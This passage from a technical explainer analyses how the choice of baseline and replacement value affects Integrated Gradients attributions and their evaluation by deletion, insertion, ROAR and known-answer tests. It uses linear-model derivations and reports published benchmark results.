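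The farthest observation often did no better than the random control. Baselines that used a constant, a blurred row, Gaussian noise or a sample of the training data usually did better. On the fraud data, all baselines performed equally well. The researchers attribute this to how the dataset was prepared, which left most of the useful information in a few features, so any reasonable ranking places those features near the top.

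Uniformly random values also did badly in these tests, although they were among the best baselines for photographs. A baseline's score on tabular data is therefore a poor guide to its score on images, even when the baseline is built the same way.

Izzo and colleagues generated 100 artificial datasets, each with five independent features whose importance and sign they drew at random. They also used records of credit-card customers, some of whom had defaulted. They computed attributions with Shapley values instead of IG. As baselines, they compared the farthest observation, zeros, average values, a sample of the training data and their own "neutral" baseline, which lies where the model is undecided.

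One of their tests measured how confident the model remained as they removed features. They used the absolute log-odds, which are 0 when the model gives both classes a probability of one half. Only the neutral baseline brought this measure steadily down to 0 on all the data, largely because it is defined as an input that leaves the model undecided. With the farthest observation, the model may end up confident again. If a customer is a clear case of default, the most different customer may be a clear case of non-default.

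In the other test, Izzo and colleagues retrained the model after removing the top features. On the artificial data, the training sample came first, followed by zeros and the neutral baseline. On the credit-card data, the neutral baseline came first. The farthest observation did not come first in either test.

### Newer vision models

There seems to be no published test of the farthest-colour baseline on a vision model from 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to a larger test on photographs is a 2022 paper by Shi, Li and Yamaguchi. According to Morasso and colleagues, it compared the farthest-colour baseline with black and Gaussian-noise baselines on ImageNet and obtained different attributions, which doesn't show which baseline was better.

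Recent studies still show that the choice of baseline can change IG's score considerably. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines with a ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet photographs. It scored them with DiffID, which is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method | Zero | Average colour | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
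| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

A blurred baseline nearly doubled the score of ordinary IG, but it was the worst of the three baselines for Spectral IG, a variant with a different path. The average colour was best for Guided IG. A baseline's result with one path method may therefore not carry over to another method, let alone another network.

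Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines with their own method on ResNet101 and on EVA-02, a more recent network that processes an image as a set of patches. Constant baselines gave results close to those from a zero baseline, and other kinds differed more. We can learn little about IG from these results, because their method has no difference factor and so doesn't ignore a colour the way IG does.

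Researchers still use deletion scores to choose between methods. In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) compared their method with nine configurations of existing methods on three networks, including a ResNet50 and a Vision Transformer, and report that theirs had the best average deletion score on all three. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods like IG may do no better than guessing on some questions about a model. Schut and colleagues respond that a good deletion score shows such methods can still do well on other tasks. That is fair, but how much a good score shows depends on the value that replaces the deleted pixels.

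### The replacement value can decide the winner

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50. They repeated the ranking with different ways of replacing the deleted pixels, which included adding noise, filling in a single value such as zero or the mean, shuffling or averaging small regions, and keeping part of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking changed greatly from one replacement to the next, and the same happened with a Vision Transformer.

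Their explanation starts from a linear model, which is simple enough for an exact answer. Suppose the model is

f(x) = b + Σ_i w_i x_i

and the test replaces feature i with the value r_i. The output then falls by

w_i × (x_i − r_i)

The gradient of a linear model is w_i everywhere, so IG with the baseline x' gives feature i the attribution

w_i × (x_i − x'_i)

If the baseline equals the replacement values, the two expressions are the same, so each attribution equals the drop in output that the test measures.

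It follows that no other ranking can get a better deletion score. Let d be the number of features and u₁, u₂, and so on the order in which the test replaces them. The first feature's effect is present in all d outputs along the curve, the second feature's in d − 1 of them, and the last feature's in only one. The sum of the outputs is

d × f(x) − Σ_j (d − j + 1) × w_{u_j} × (x_{u_j} − r_{u_j})

This is smallest when the largest falls come first, where the multiplier is largest. IG with baseline r ranks the features in that order, so other methods can at best tie with it.

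Picard and colleagues prove that when every replacement value is 0, IG with a zero baseline is optimal, along with three other methods that produce the same order in a linear model. They also consider a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, and conclude that plain gradients are optimal. But this noise raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so ranking by gradients gives the fastest rise instead of the fastest fall. Their main point still holds, because the best order with noise depends only on the weights, whereas with zeros it also depends on the pixel values.

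The same rule shows what a test can do to the farthest-colour baseline. Consider a model that responds to one light pixel and one dark one:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + (1 − x₂)

For the input (0.6, 0.1), the output is 1.5. With a black baseline, the attributions are 0.6 and −0.1, so the light pixel ranks first. The farthest-colour baseline is (0, 1), which gives 0.6 and 0.9, so the dark pixel ranks first. The output then changes as follows:

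| Ranking | Replacing with black | Replacing with the farthest colour |
|---|---|---|
| Light pixel first (black baseline) | 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.5, 0.9, 0 |
| Dark pixel first (farthest-colour baseline) | 1.5, 1.6, 1.0 | 1.5, 0.6, 0 |

The black baseline scores better in the first test and the farthest-colour baseline scores better in the second, although both tests use the same model, image and pair of rankings.

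### Tests that can't detect baseline blindness

A test that replaces pixels with black can't detect the fault that the farthest-colour baseline is meant to repair. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so black pixels always appear not to matter. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline is therefore not penalised for ignoring a killer whale's black skin. A method that ranks the skin highly scores worse, because the first replacements leave the image unchanged.

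Other replacement values have similar gaps. Replacing pixels with an average colour can't reveal the importance of pixels that already have that colour. Blurring hardly alters the middle of a large, even area, so the inside of a dark object may stay dark. The tests on Inception V4 used these two replacements, which are fairer to dark pixels than black would be but still don't test every colour equally.

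The effect may also have lowered Tan's scores for MNIST. On some of the networks Tan studied, the uniform input with the highest entropy was a dark grey, about 13 percent of the way from black to white. If the replacement values in the test were similar, replacing a black background pixel would barely change its value, while replacing a white stroke pixel would change it a lot. A network that recognises an open 4 by its gap would then seem not to use the gap. The farthest-colour baseline, which lets background pixels get credit, would score badly even where that credit was right.

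Tan's test also favours Tan's own proposal, because it takes its replacement values from the same input that Tan recommends as an IG baseline. In a linear model, no other baseline could score higher. In the tests, a version of it came first on both MNIST networks, but Gaussian noise scored slightly higher on ResNet18. Tan chose the replacement values for a principled reason, to remove as much information as possible, but the results can't count as independent support for the baseline.

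An obvious reply is to run a test with replacement values on the opposite side of the range. One early approach came close. According to Tan, the paper that introduced ablation tests reversed the sign of each pixel. On a scale from −1 to 1, this turns a light pixel dark and a dark one light, which might seem to suit the farthest-colour baseline. But in a linear model, the output falls by

w_i × (x_i − (−x_i)) = 2 × w_i × x_i

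This is twice the attribution that IG gives with a baseline of 0, which is mid-grey on this scale. The test therefore favours a mid-grey baseline. It also can't detect that this baseline ignores mid-grey pixels, because reversing the sign of 0 leaves it at 0.

Replacing each pixel with its farthest colour would avoid that gap, since every pixel would change by at least half the range. However, a later replacement can restore a feature that an earlier one removed. In the model that detects an edge between two pixels, f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², a black pixel next to a white one scores 1. Turning the black pixel white removes the edge, and the score drops to 0. Turning the other pixel black then creates a new edge, and the score returns to 1. At the end of such a test on a photograph, the network would receive a crude negative of the whole object.

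### Unfamiliar images

Replacing pixels also produces images unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a thousand grey pixels scattered across it. If the network's score falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the image's strange appearance. Hooker and colleagues made this objection in 2019, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* takes it seriously, though the images along IG's own path are unfamiliar too.

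Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was to the network by recording the distance between the network's internal response to it and the nearest response to a training image. In deletion tests, 80 percent of the score came from steps where the images were still fairly ordinary, whereas the same share came from steps with unfamiliar images in insertion tests, which begin with an image made entirely of replacement values.

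On ResNet50, the insertion rankings were much more stable than the deletion rankings. Picard and colleagues think this is because the insertion test favours methods that make the image look ordinary again in the fewest steps, whatever the replacement value was. If they are right, the stability doesn't show that insertion is the better test.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as DiffID does, doesn't solve the problem either. Another group had proposed this to get more stable rankings, but when Picard and colleagues tried it with 10 replacement values and 12 attribution methods, the ranking still depended on the replacement value. They suggest that the other group's results looked stable because it had used only replacement values that remove little information.

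They also found a trade-off, because replacement values that removed more information made the images less familiar. For most replacement values, the network predicted some class confidently even after the test had replaced the entire image.

Filling the gap realistically from the rest of the picture doesn't avoid this. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a method correctly ranks the snow first, a program that fills the gap realistically will paint in more snow, so the score stays high and a correct explanation fails the test. They instead search for an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer and take the replacement values from it. This achieved a better balance than the other methods they tried, but each network needs its own image.

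### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It replaces the top features throughout the training and test data, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new model was trained on altered images, a drop should mean that useful information was removed, rather than that the images were unlike the training data.

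The test takes a lot of computation, because every attribution method and every proportion of removed features needs its own training run. Izzo and colleagues cut their credit-card data from 29,351 customers to a few hundred to use the test.

ROAR can also reject a correct explanation. Suppose two features always have the same value, and a model uses only the first. An accurate method gives all the credit to that feature. ROAR removes it and trains a new model, which learns to use the second feature and loses no accuracy. The first feature then appears unimportant, even though the original model relied on it entirely.

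Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are rarely identical, but they are often similar enough for this to matter. The test can also err in the other direction. If a method removes pixels in the shape of an 8 from every picture of an 8, the new model can recognise the digit by the shape of the hole, so accuracy stays high even though the method found every stroke.

ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class remains in the data without the removed features, while an ablation test without retraining measures how a particular model reacts to altered inputs. The test without retraining is more relevant to whether a trained network used the whale's black skin, despite its problems with replacement values. Izzo and colleagues reduced the problem of correlated features by generating independent ones for their artificial data, which makes that ROAR result easier to interpret than the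 one for credit cards.

### Tests with a known answer

Comparing a map with a hand-drawn outline of the object requires no replacement values. Myana and colleagues did this for several methods alongside their deletion tests, and the two sets of results differed sharply. On ResNet101, IDGI, a variant of IG that weights pixels by their squared gradients, had the best deletion score of six methods, but its maps overlapped least with the objects. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had the worst insertion score and the second-best overlap.

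Part of this disagreement comes from how they measured overlap. They scaled each map from 0 to 1 and counted the pixels above a series of thresholds, so a map with a few very bright pixels covers little of the object even if it ranks the rest correctly. More importantly, an outline shows where the object is, but the network may not have used that area.

The MNIST digits with the altered corner, a version of a dataset called decoy MNIST, were designed to expose that mistake. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also describes a second alteration, which scatters noise across the whole image and encodes the digit in its brightness. On these images, the map for a network with over 99 percent accuracy looked just like the map for an untrained one. A test that requires the two maps to differ would reject a correct explanation.

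Decoy MNIST would also be a good test of the farthest-colour baseline, though the article shows only maps from expected gradients. The corner's brightness is 255 × y/9 for the digit y, so it is black for a 0, dark grey for a 1 and white for a 9. With a black baseline, IG can't give the corner any credit in a picture of a 0, even if the network relies on it completely. For a 1, the corner's difference factor is only 11 percent of the range.

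The farthest-colour baseline has a white corner for the digits 0 to 4 and a black one for 5 to 9, so the corner's difference factor is at least 56 percent of the range for every digit. The baseline's corner also always encodes the wrong digit, since white means 9 and black means 0. If the corner were still missing from the maps, the difference factor could not be the reason. The rest of the image would still be a problem because the baseline contains a negative of the digit there, and the maps would show how much credit this takes from the corner.

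## Do blurred, random or averaged baselines avoid ignoring a colour?

The farthest-colour baseline differs from the photograph in every channel of every pixel, but it is close to the photograph's negative. Other baselines, such as a blurred photograph, random noise or a collection of other photographs, give up that guarantee to represent absence more naturally. *BEE* (2025) notes that each type models missing information differently, so the attribution maps differ too. These baselines don't single out black, but most still hide something, as simple models show.

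### Blurred copies

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* takes the blurred baseline from Fong and Vedaldi, who blur parts of an image to delete them. Each baseline pixel is a weighted average of the original pixel and its neighbours, so the difference factor measures how much a pixel differs from its surroundings. A drawback, according to the article, is that this baseline favours fine detail.

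Consider six pixels with a sharp edge in the middle, and a blur that averages each pixel with its two neighbours. (The colours continue beyond both ends.)

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred baseline | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference factor | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Only the two pixels at the edge can get credit. The other four match the baseline, so Integrated Gradients (IG) gives them none, however the model uses them. The middle of the killer whale's black side and the middle of a large white patch would both be missing from the map. Gradual shading doesn't help, because the middle pixel of an even gradient matches its own blur. For example, the average of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 is 0.3.

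A wider blur lets IG credit pixels farther from an edge, but it also moves the baseline towards a single colour, the photograph's average, which IG then ignores. For XRAI, the region-based method by Kapishnikov and colleagues, Google Cloud offers a blurred baseline in place of black and starts the path from a "maximally blurred image". If that image has lost nearly all its detail, the ignored colour is close to the photograph's average.

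A blurred baseline is a reasonable choice for finding out which edges and textures a network uses, but a poor one if the network might rely on a large area of plain colour.

### Uniform noise

The uniform baseline gives every channel a random value from the valid range, so it doesn't consistently ignore any particular colour, but some channels still match by chance. With 8-bit values, each channel has a 1 in 256 chance of an exact match, so on average about 588 of the 150,528 channels in a 224 by 224 photograph match exactly. Near matches are much more common. On a scale from 0 to 1, a channel in the middle of the range has a 10 percent chance of being within 0.05 of its baseline value.

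A random baseline makes the attribution map speckled. In an evenly black area where every gradient is 1, the attributions range from 0 to −1, and their pattern reproduces the random baseline.

Kapishnikov and colleagues object to random baselines for this reason and because the map changes with every run. Averaging over many random images reduces both problems. For instance, the example code in CoCalc's *Integrated gradients* generates several noise images, runs IG with each and averages the signed attributions.

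Averaging over many random baselines removes the accidental matches, but the method then ignores mid-grey in every photograph. In a linear model with weight w, one random baseline x' gives a pixel of value x the attribution w(x − x'). The average of x' over many draws is 0.5, so the averaged attribution is close to w(x − 0.5), the same as with a single mid-grey baseline.

### Gaussian noise around the image

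The Gaussian baseline adds random noise ε to the photograph, so x' = x + ε and the difference factor is −ε. Unusually, this factor does not depend on the pixel's colour, except for pixels near the ends of the range.

Unfortunately, the resulting attributions are mostly noise. In a linear model, each one is −wε, a random number whose average is 0. Averaging over more baselines moves every pixel's attribution closer to 0, however important the pixel is.

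In a non-linear model the average is not zero, but it measures something odd. For noise with a small standard deviation σ, the gradient along the path is roughly the gradient at the photograph plus a correction proportional to the noise. The first part averages out when multiplied by −ε. The correction leaves

attribution_i ≈ −(σ²/2) × ∂²f/∂x_i²

The second derivative is the rate at which the gradient changes, so a pixel with a large but steady gradient gets almost no credit. In a ReLU network, the second derivative is zero inside each linear region, so all the credit comes from noise that pushes the image across a boundary between regions.

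Wider noise behaves differently because pixels have to stay within the valid range. Noise can only lighten a black pixel, so the baseline is on average lighter than the pixel and the differences no longer cancel. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that the Gaussian baseline turns into the uniform one as σ grows. Its tests used σ = 1, which is half the range if pixels run from −1 to 1 and wide enough for much of the mid-grey bias to return.

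The article also compares this baseline with the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the input. That version takes gradients only at the noisy image, not along the path, and multiplies each by x + ε, whereas averaged IG multiplies by the noise alone. In a linear model, the extra x makes SmoothGrad's average wx, the same as IG with a baseline of zeros, so this version ignores black pixels if black is coded as 0.

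### Black and white together

XRAI computes IG twice, once with a black baseline and once with a white one. Kapishnikov and colleagues justify the pair by adding the two distances. For any pixel value x between 0 and 1,

|x − 0| + |x − 1| = 1

so, they argue, every pixel gets "an equal chance of contributing" whatever its colour.

The sum is right, but it adds absolute values, and IG's difference factors have signs. A black baseline gives x and a white one gives x − 1. In a linear model, the average of the two attributions is

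(wx + w(x − 1)) / 2 = w(x − 0.5)

This is the mid-grey result again, now from only two baselines. On the four-pixel strip, where every weight is 1, the two ways of combining the maps look like this:

| | Pixel 0.1 | Pixel 0.49 | Pixel 0.51 | Pixel 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black baseline | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| White baseline | −0.9 | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.1 |
| Average with signs | −0.4 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
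| Average of absolute values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row does what the argument promises. The model treats the four pixels alike, and so does the map.

However, XRAI can't easily use that row. It divides the photograph into overlapping segments and repeatedly picks the one with the highest attribution per unit of area, which relies on positive and negative values cancelling where they should. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a cat and a dog, the attributions for "cat" have a positive sum inside the box around the cat and a negative sum inside the box around the dog. With absolute values, no segment could have a negative sum, and the dog would count in favour of "cat". XRAI's region step therefore needs signed attributions, so the linear-model result applies to it.

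Scoring regions instead of single pixels could reduce the effect, since a mid-grey pixel is scored together with the rest of its segment. But segments usually follow colour, so a plain grey object may well form its own segment.

Taking absolute values at the end doesn't help either. PAIR's *Saliency Library*, the code for XRAI and several other methods from a Google research group, has one display function that adds up the absolute values of a pixel's channels and another that keeps the signs. Both functions take a finished map as input, so if the attributions from the two baselines have already cancelled, they receive −0.01 and 0.01 for the strip's middle pixels and show almost nothing there.

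The equal treatment in the last row requires taking the absolute value of each map before averaging. The attributions then no longer sum to a difference in output, and noise that might have cancelled between the two maps adds up instead.

### Expected gradients

The pair of black and white is somewhat arbitrary. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks which colours one should average over and why, and finds training images a more natural answer, because they are examples of what the network expects to see. Expected gradients, introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, is IG averaged over such images:

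EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x'_i) × ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i]

Here E means the average over all choices of x' and α, where x' is a random training image and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Computing a full path for every training image would take far too long, so the paper estimates the average by sampling:

1. Draw a training image x' and a position α.
2. Compute the gradient at that one point on the line from x' to x, and multiply it by x_i − x'_i.
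3. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

Each sample needs a single gradient. The paper's own maps for MNIST and CIFAR-10 use 100 samples.

Expected gradients keeps a form of completeness, in that its attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. For an accurate network with 1,000 equally common classes, the average softmax score for any one class is about 0.001, so the method meets the near-zero rule of IG's inventors without a search for a suitable image. With three equally common classes of skin lesion, the average would be about a third, and the attributions for a confident diagnosis would add up to only about two-thirds.

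### The average colour takes the place of black

According to the paper, the problem of IG ignoring black pixels "can be solved by integrating gradients over multiple references".

For black in particular, this is usually true. In a linear model the gradient is w_i everywhere, so it comes out of the average:

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x'_i) × w_i] = w_i × (x_i − μ_i)

where μ_i is the average value of feature i in the training images. A black pixel gets credit because black is far from average. But a pixel of the average colour gets none, just as a black pixel gets none with a black baseline. For ImageNet, the average is a brownish grey of about (0.49, 0.46, 0.41). The killer whale's skin reappears, and in a linear model a greyish-brown sparrow would fade.

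The same calculation works for a fixed set of baselines of any size, and for weighted averages. Anh (2025), who sees the lack of a universal neutral reference as the main difficulty, gives some baselines more weight than others. In a linear model, this only changes which average colour is ignored. Sarpong and Commey list the average image and a sample of training images as separate choices of reference, but in a linear model both produce the same map, and the average image needs only one path.

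The average is taken at each position, so the hidden colour can vary across the picture. MNIST digits have black borders. Where a border pixel is black in every training image, it matches every baseline, so expected gradients gives a black pixel there exactly 0 for any model, just as a single black baseline would. In decoy MNIST, the brightness of the top left corner depends on the digit and averages about 0.5 if the digits are equally common. With a linear model, the corner would then get the most credit for the digits 0 and 9 and the least for 4 and 5, whose corner brightness is only 0.06 from the average.

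### What non-linearity changes

With a single black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of 0 from any network. Averaging over several baselines doesn't always give 0 to a pixel that matches their average colour, because the pixel still differs from most of the individual baselines and, since real networks aren't linear, the attributions from those baselines don't have to cancel.

Let G_i be the average gradient along the path from one particular baseline. It depends on which baseline that is. The attribution then splits into two parts:

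EG_i(x) = (x_i − μ_i) × E[G_i] − Cov(x'_i, G_i)

The covariance measures whether lighter baselines come with larger or smaller gradients. In a linear model G_i is constant, so the covariance is 0 and only the first part is left. For a pixel of the average colour, the first part is 0, so any credit comes from the covariance.

A model that responds most strongly to mid-grey shows how large the second part can be:

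f(x) = 1 − 2|x − 0.5|

The output is 1 for mid-grey and 0 for black and white. With black and white baselines, a mid-grey pixel gets an attribution of 1 from each baseline, and so 1 on average, because both paths end with a rise in output from 0 to 1. The linear result would give the pixel no credit, since mid-grey is the average of the two baselines.

Averaging a black and a white baseline also works in a case where the farthest-colour baseline fails. For the edge detector (x₁ − x₂)² and a black pixel next to a white one, the farthest-colour baseline gave both pixels 0. A black baseline gives the whole output of 1 to the white pixel and a white baseline gives it to the black pixel, so each pixel averages 0.5.

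For additive models, which apply a separate function g_i to each feature, there is an exact answer:

EG_i(x) = g_i(x_i) − E[g_i(x'_i)]

The attribution is 0 when the model's response to the pixel equals its average response to the baselines. If g_i is continuous, at least one value in the pixel's range meets this condition, because the average of a function lies between its lowest and highest values. So in this class of models, any fixed set of baselines leaves at least one colour that can receive an attribution of 0.

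It need not be the average colour, though. The darkness detector, max(0, 0.5 − x), outputs 0.5 for black and 0 for white. With the pair as baselines, the average output is 0.25, and the attributions are as follows:

| Pixel | Output | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The pixel that vanishes is dark grey, a colour the detector does respond to. In a map of absolute values, a white pixel would be as bright as a black one.

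These zeros are easier to defend than the ones on the whale's skin. They mark pixels that affect the output about as much as a typical baseline would, so they can fairly be read as "nothing unusual here". The hypothetical patient with low blood sugar best supports this view. If most patients in the training data are healthy and the average risk score is 0.02, then a patient with a blood sugar level of 20 and a risk score of 0.71 gets an attribution of 0.69, whereas a baseline of zeros gave −0.29.

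The comparison is less natural for photographs, which have no normal colours. Still, partly ignoring brownish-grey is a smaller fault than completely ignoring black, if dark objects matter more to the user than brownish-grey ones.

### The cost of sampling

Expected gradients avoids colour blindness but converges more slowly than IG, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* calls it subjective whether this trade-off is acceptable.

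In the linear model, IG needs one gradient for an exact answer. With k random training images as baselines, the standard error of a pixel's attribution is |w| × s/√k, where s is the standard deviation of that pixel across the training data. If s is 0.25 and w is 1, the error is about 0.056 with 20 samples, 0.025 with 100 and 0.011 with 500. A black or white pixel has an attribution of around 0.5 in size, so even 20 samples give a fairly good estimate. The strip's two middle pixels have attributions of about 0.01 if the average is 0.5, so 500 samples would often get the sign wrong.

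The amount of computation matters less when expected gradients is part of training, which is what it was designed for. Training then penalises the network for unwanted attributions, such as those that jump sharply between neighbouring pixels. One sample per image at each training step is enough because the errors average out over many steps, and the other images in the batch can serve as baselines.

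The paper also compared expected gradients with IG on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 related measures of how well a method finds the important features. Expected gradients did better on 17. The margins were mostly small, for example 3.731 against 3.667, and the 17 results are not independent because the measures share the same data. The data weren't images, so the comparison doesn't test whether either method ignores a colour.

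### References from similar images

Another criticism, made by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), is that expected gradients often gives the background too much credit. Their evidence is a set of example maps, but the network may really have used the background in those examples. A plausible reason for the effect is that training images differ from the photograph as much in the background as in the object, so background pixels have large difference factors too.

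Their method, Local Path Integration (LPI), draws the baselines only from training images that the network treats similarly. It works in four steps:

1. Run the network on all the training images and record the logits.
2. Group the images into clusters with similar logits, and find the cluster to which the input belongs.
3. Divide that cluster into smaller ones and take the image nearest the centre of each as its representative.
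4. Apply the sampling procedure of expected gradients to these representatives, choosing those from larger groups more often.

The aim is to satisfy weak dependence, which holds if the baselines lie in the input's own linear region, but LPI falls far short of this. Yang and colleagues used nine clusters for one network and seven for the other, so each cluster covers more than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes on average. The references are more similar than random ones, but they are hardly local.

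They tested LPI on the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and allowed each path method below 20 gradients per photograph. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |
| Plain gradients | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
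| IG, black baseline | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| LPI | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

LPI and expected gradients, which both use many baselines, beat IG with a black baseline in every column. LPI clearly beats expected gradients on insertion but only barely on deletion. On ResNet-34, plain gradients had by far the best deletion score and IG did worse than a random ranking, although Yang and colleagues write that LPI consistently outperforms the related methods.

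The set-up also favours some methods. Yang and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with an average colour, and in a linear model this kind of test favours a baseline that matches the replacement values. That helps methods whose baselines average out to a similar colour and puts a black baseline at a disadvantage. Twenty samples is also few for expected gradients, whose score on ResNet-34 rose with more. LPI needed only five samples there to beat expected gradients with 20, so it takes less computation per explanation after an initial run of the network on the whole training set.

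The linear result also applies to references that resemble the photograph. In a linear model, LPI's attribution is w times the difference between the photograph and the cluster's average. If the cluster for a killer whale contains many photographs of dark animals in the middle of blue water, that average is dark in the middle too, so the black skin loses some of its attribution. The more the references resemble the photograph, the less attribution their shared features receive.

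### Baselines along the path

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) needs no training images. It samples baselines from the straight line between an ordinary baseline x', such as black, and the photograph, then runs IG from each sampled baseline and averages the results. If x' is black, the sampled baselines are dimmed copies of the photograph.

The average simplifies neatly. IG from a point s on the line covers only the rest of the line, from s to 1. A gradient at position α therefore counts only for the baselines that lie before it, and if these are spread evenly, their share is α. The whole procedure reduces to one weighted integral:

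PSIG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

A program can calculate this along a single path with the same amount of computation as IG. With m steps, the error for smooth models shrinks in proportion to 1/m, compared with 1/√m for random sampling.

Kamalov and colleagues also prove that if the gradients contain random noise, the variance of the attributions falls to a third of IG's. They checked this on three functions of three variables, with 1,000 trials each. For the linear function, the variance fell from 0.00992 to 0.00333.

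The attributions shrink along with the variance, so the gain is smaller than it seems. In a linear model the weight α averages 0.5, so every attribution is half of IG's. Halving IG's map would have cut the variance further, to a quarter. The noise has therefore gone up by about 15 percent relative to the size of the attributions.

The weighting also works poorly for networks that saturate, because it emphasises the later part of the path, where the output is flat. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the path-sampled version attributes only 0.25 to the input instead of 1. Miglani and colleagues found that this flat part of the path produces the noisier maps.

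Using dimmed copies of the photograph as baselines does nothing to fix baseline blindness, because the factor (x_i − x'_i) still multiplies the integral. A pixel that is black in the photograph is black in every dimmed copy, so it matches every baseline and the factor is always zero. On the four-pixel strip, starting from black gives attributions of 0.05, 0.245, 0.255 and 0.45, so the lightest pixel still gets nine times as much credit as the darkest.

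## Can the baseline be fitted to the model instead?

An image that looks empty to a person may still be informative for the network. Tan gives the example of a classifier that separates black images from white ones, for which a black image is a clear example of one class. The average training image needn't be neutral for the model either, even if it is typical of the data. Several researchers therefore use the model itself to find an input that is uninformative for it.

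A baseline fitted to the model is still an image, so Integrated Gradients (IG) assigns zero attribution to any pixel where the baseline matches the photograph. The hope is that the model doesn't use those pixels, in which case zero is the correct attribution.

### The input that leaves the model least certain

Tan's maximum-entropy baseline is the input that gives the model's output the highest entropy,

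H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the model's probability for class c. To find the baseline, Tan computes the gradient of the entropy with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats. One search per model is enough, because the same baseline serves every image. In one version all pixels share a single value, and in the other they can differ.

Tan first tried this on artificial tabular data in which only certain features determined the label, so the correct explanation was known in advance. IG came closest to that explanation with a baseline near the point of highest entropy. A zero baseline did much worse, but the main published curves are for an input whose features are all 0 and so match that baseline exactly. Tan reports consistent results for other inputs.

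The correct attributions for MNIST aren't known, so Tan combined the maps of 17 attribution methods, including IG, and looked for the uniform baseline whose map agreed best with the combination. For 100 digits per network, the best baseline values clustered near the highest-entropy value. In two more networks, the highest-entropy value was well away from zero, and the best baselines moved in the same direction. One of these was the first network with its inputs recoded, so some movement was expected. The result also depends on how reliable the 17 methods are.

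Neither version was consistently better in Tan's ablation tests, which favour this baseline. On the fully connected network, the version with varying pixels scored 0.321 and the uniform one scored 0.277. On the convolutional network, they scored 0.511 and 0.542 respectively.

High output entropy also doesn't mean that an input is empty, because evidence for different classes can balance. Suppose a two-class model has the logit x₁ − x₂. Its entropy is highest whenever the two pixels are equal, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both maximum-entropy baselines. For the input (1, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns all the attribution to the first pixel with the baseline (0, 0) and to the second with (1, 1), so in each case a pixel that the model uses gets none.

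The uniform version also ignores its own colour, a dark grey on some of Tan's MNIST networks.

### An input at the decision threshold

Izzo and colleagues define neutrality by how people use the model. If a bank refuses a loan when the predicted risk of default exceeds 20 percent, a prediction of 20 percent is neutral because it lies on the boundary between approving and refusing the loan. They used a threshold of 50 percent in their tests.

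Even a one-layer network usually has infinitely many inputs at the threshold. Izzo and colleagues choose one where each feature that raises the output is at percentile p of its distribution and each feature that lowers the output is at percentile 100 − p. If a model predicts repayment from income and debt, the baseline customer might be at the 40th percentile for income and the 60th for debt.

They prove that such a baseline exists for one layer. The output is lowest when p is 0, because every feature then has its least favourable value, and highest when p is 100. If the output changes continuously in between, it must cross the threshold somewhere, and a program can find the crossing by raising p in small steps. The proof assumes that the features have continuous distributions, which excludes yes-or-no features.

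For a deeper network, the method treats each neuron as a one-layer network and works backwards from the output. A neuron that feeds 100 others needs 100 copies, because each of those 100 may require a different value from it. Two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a single output produce 10,000 baselines, and a third hidden layer of the same size raises the number to a million. This makes the method impractical for ordinary image networks.

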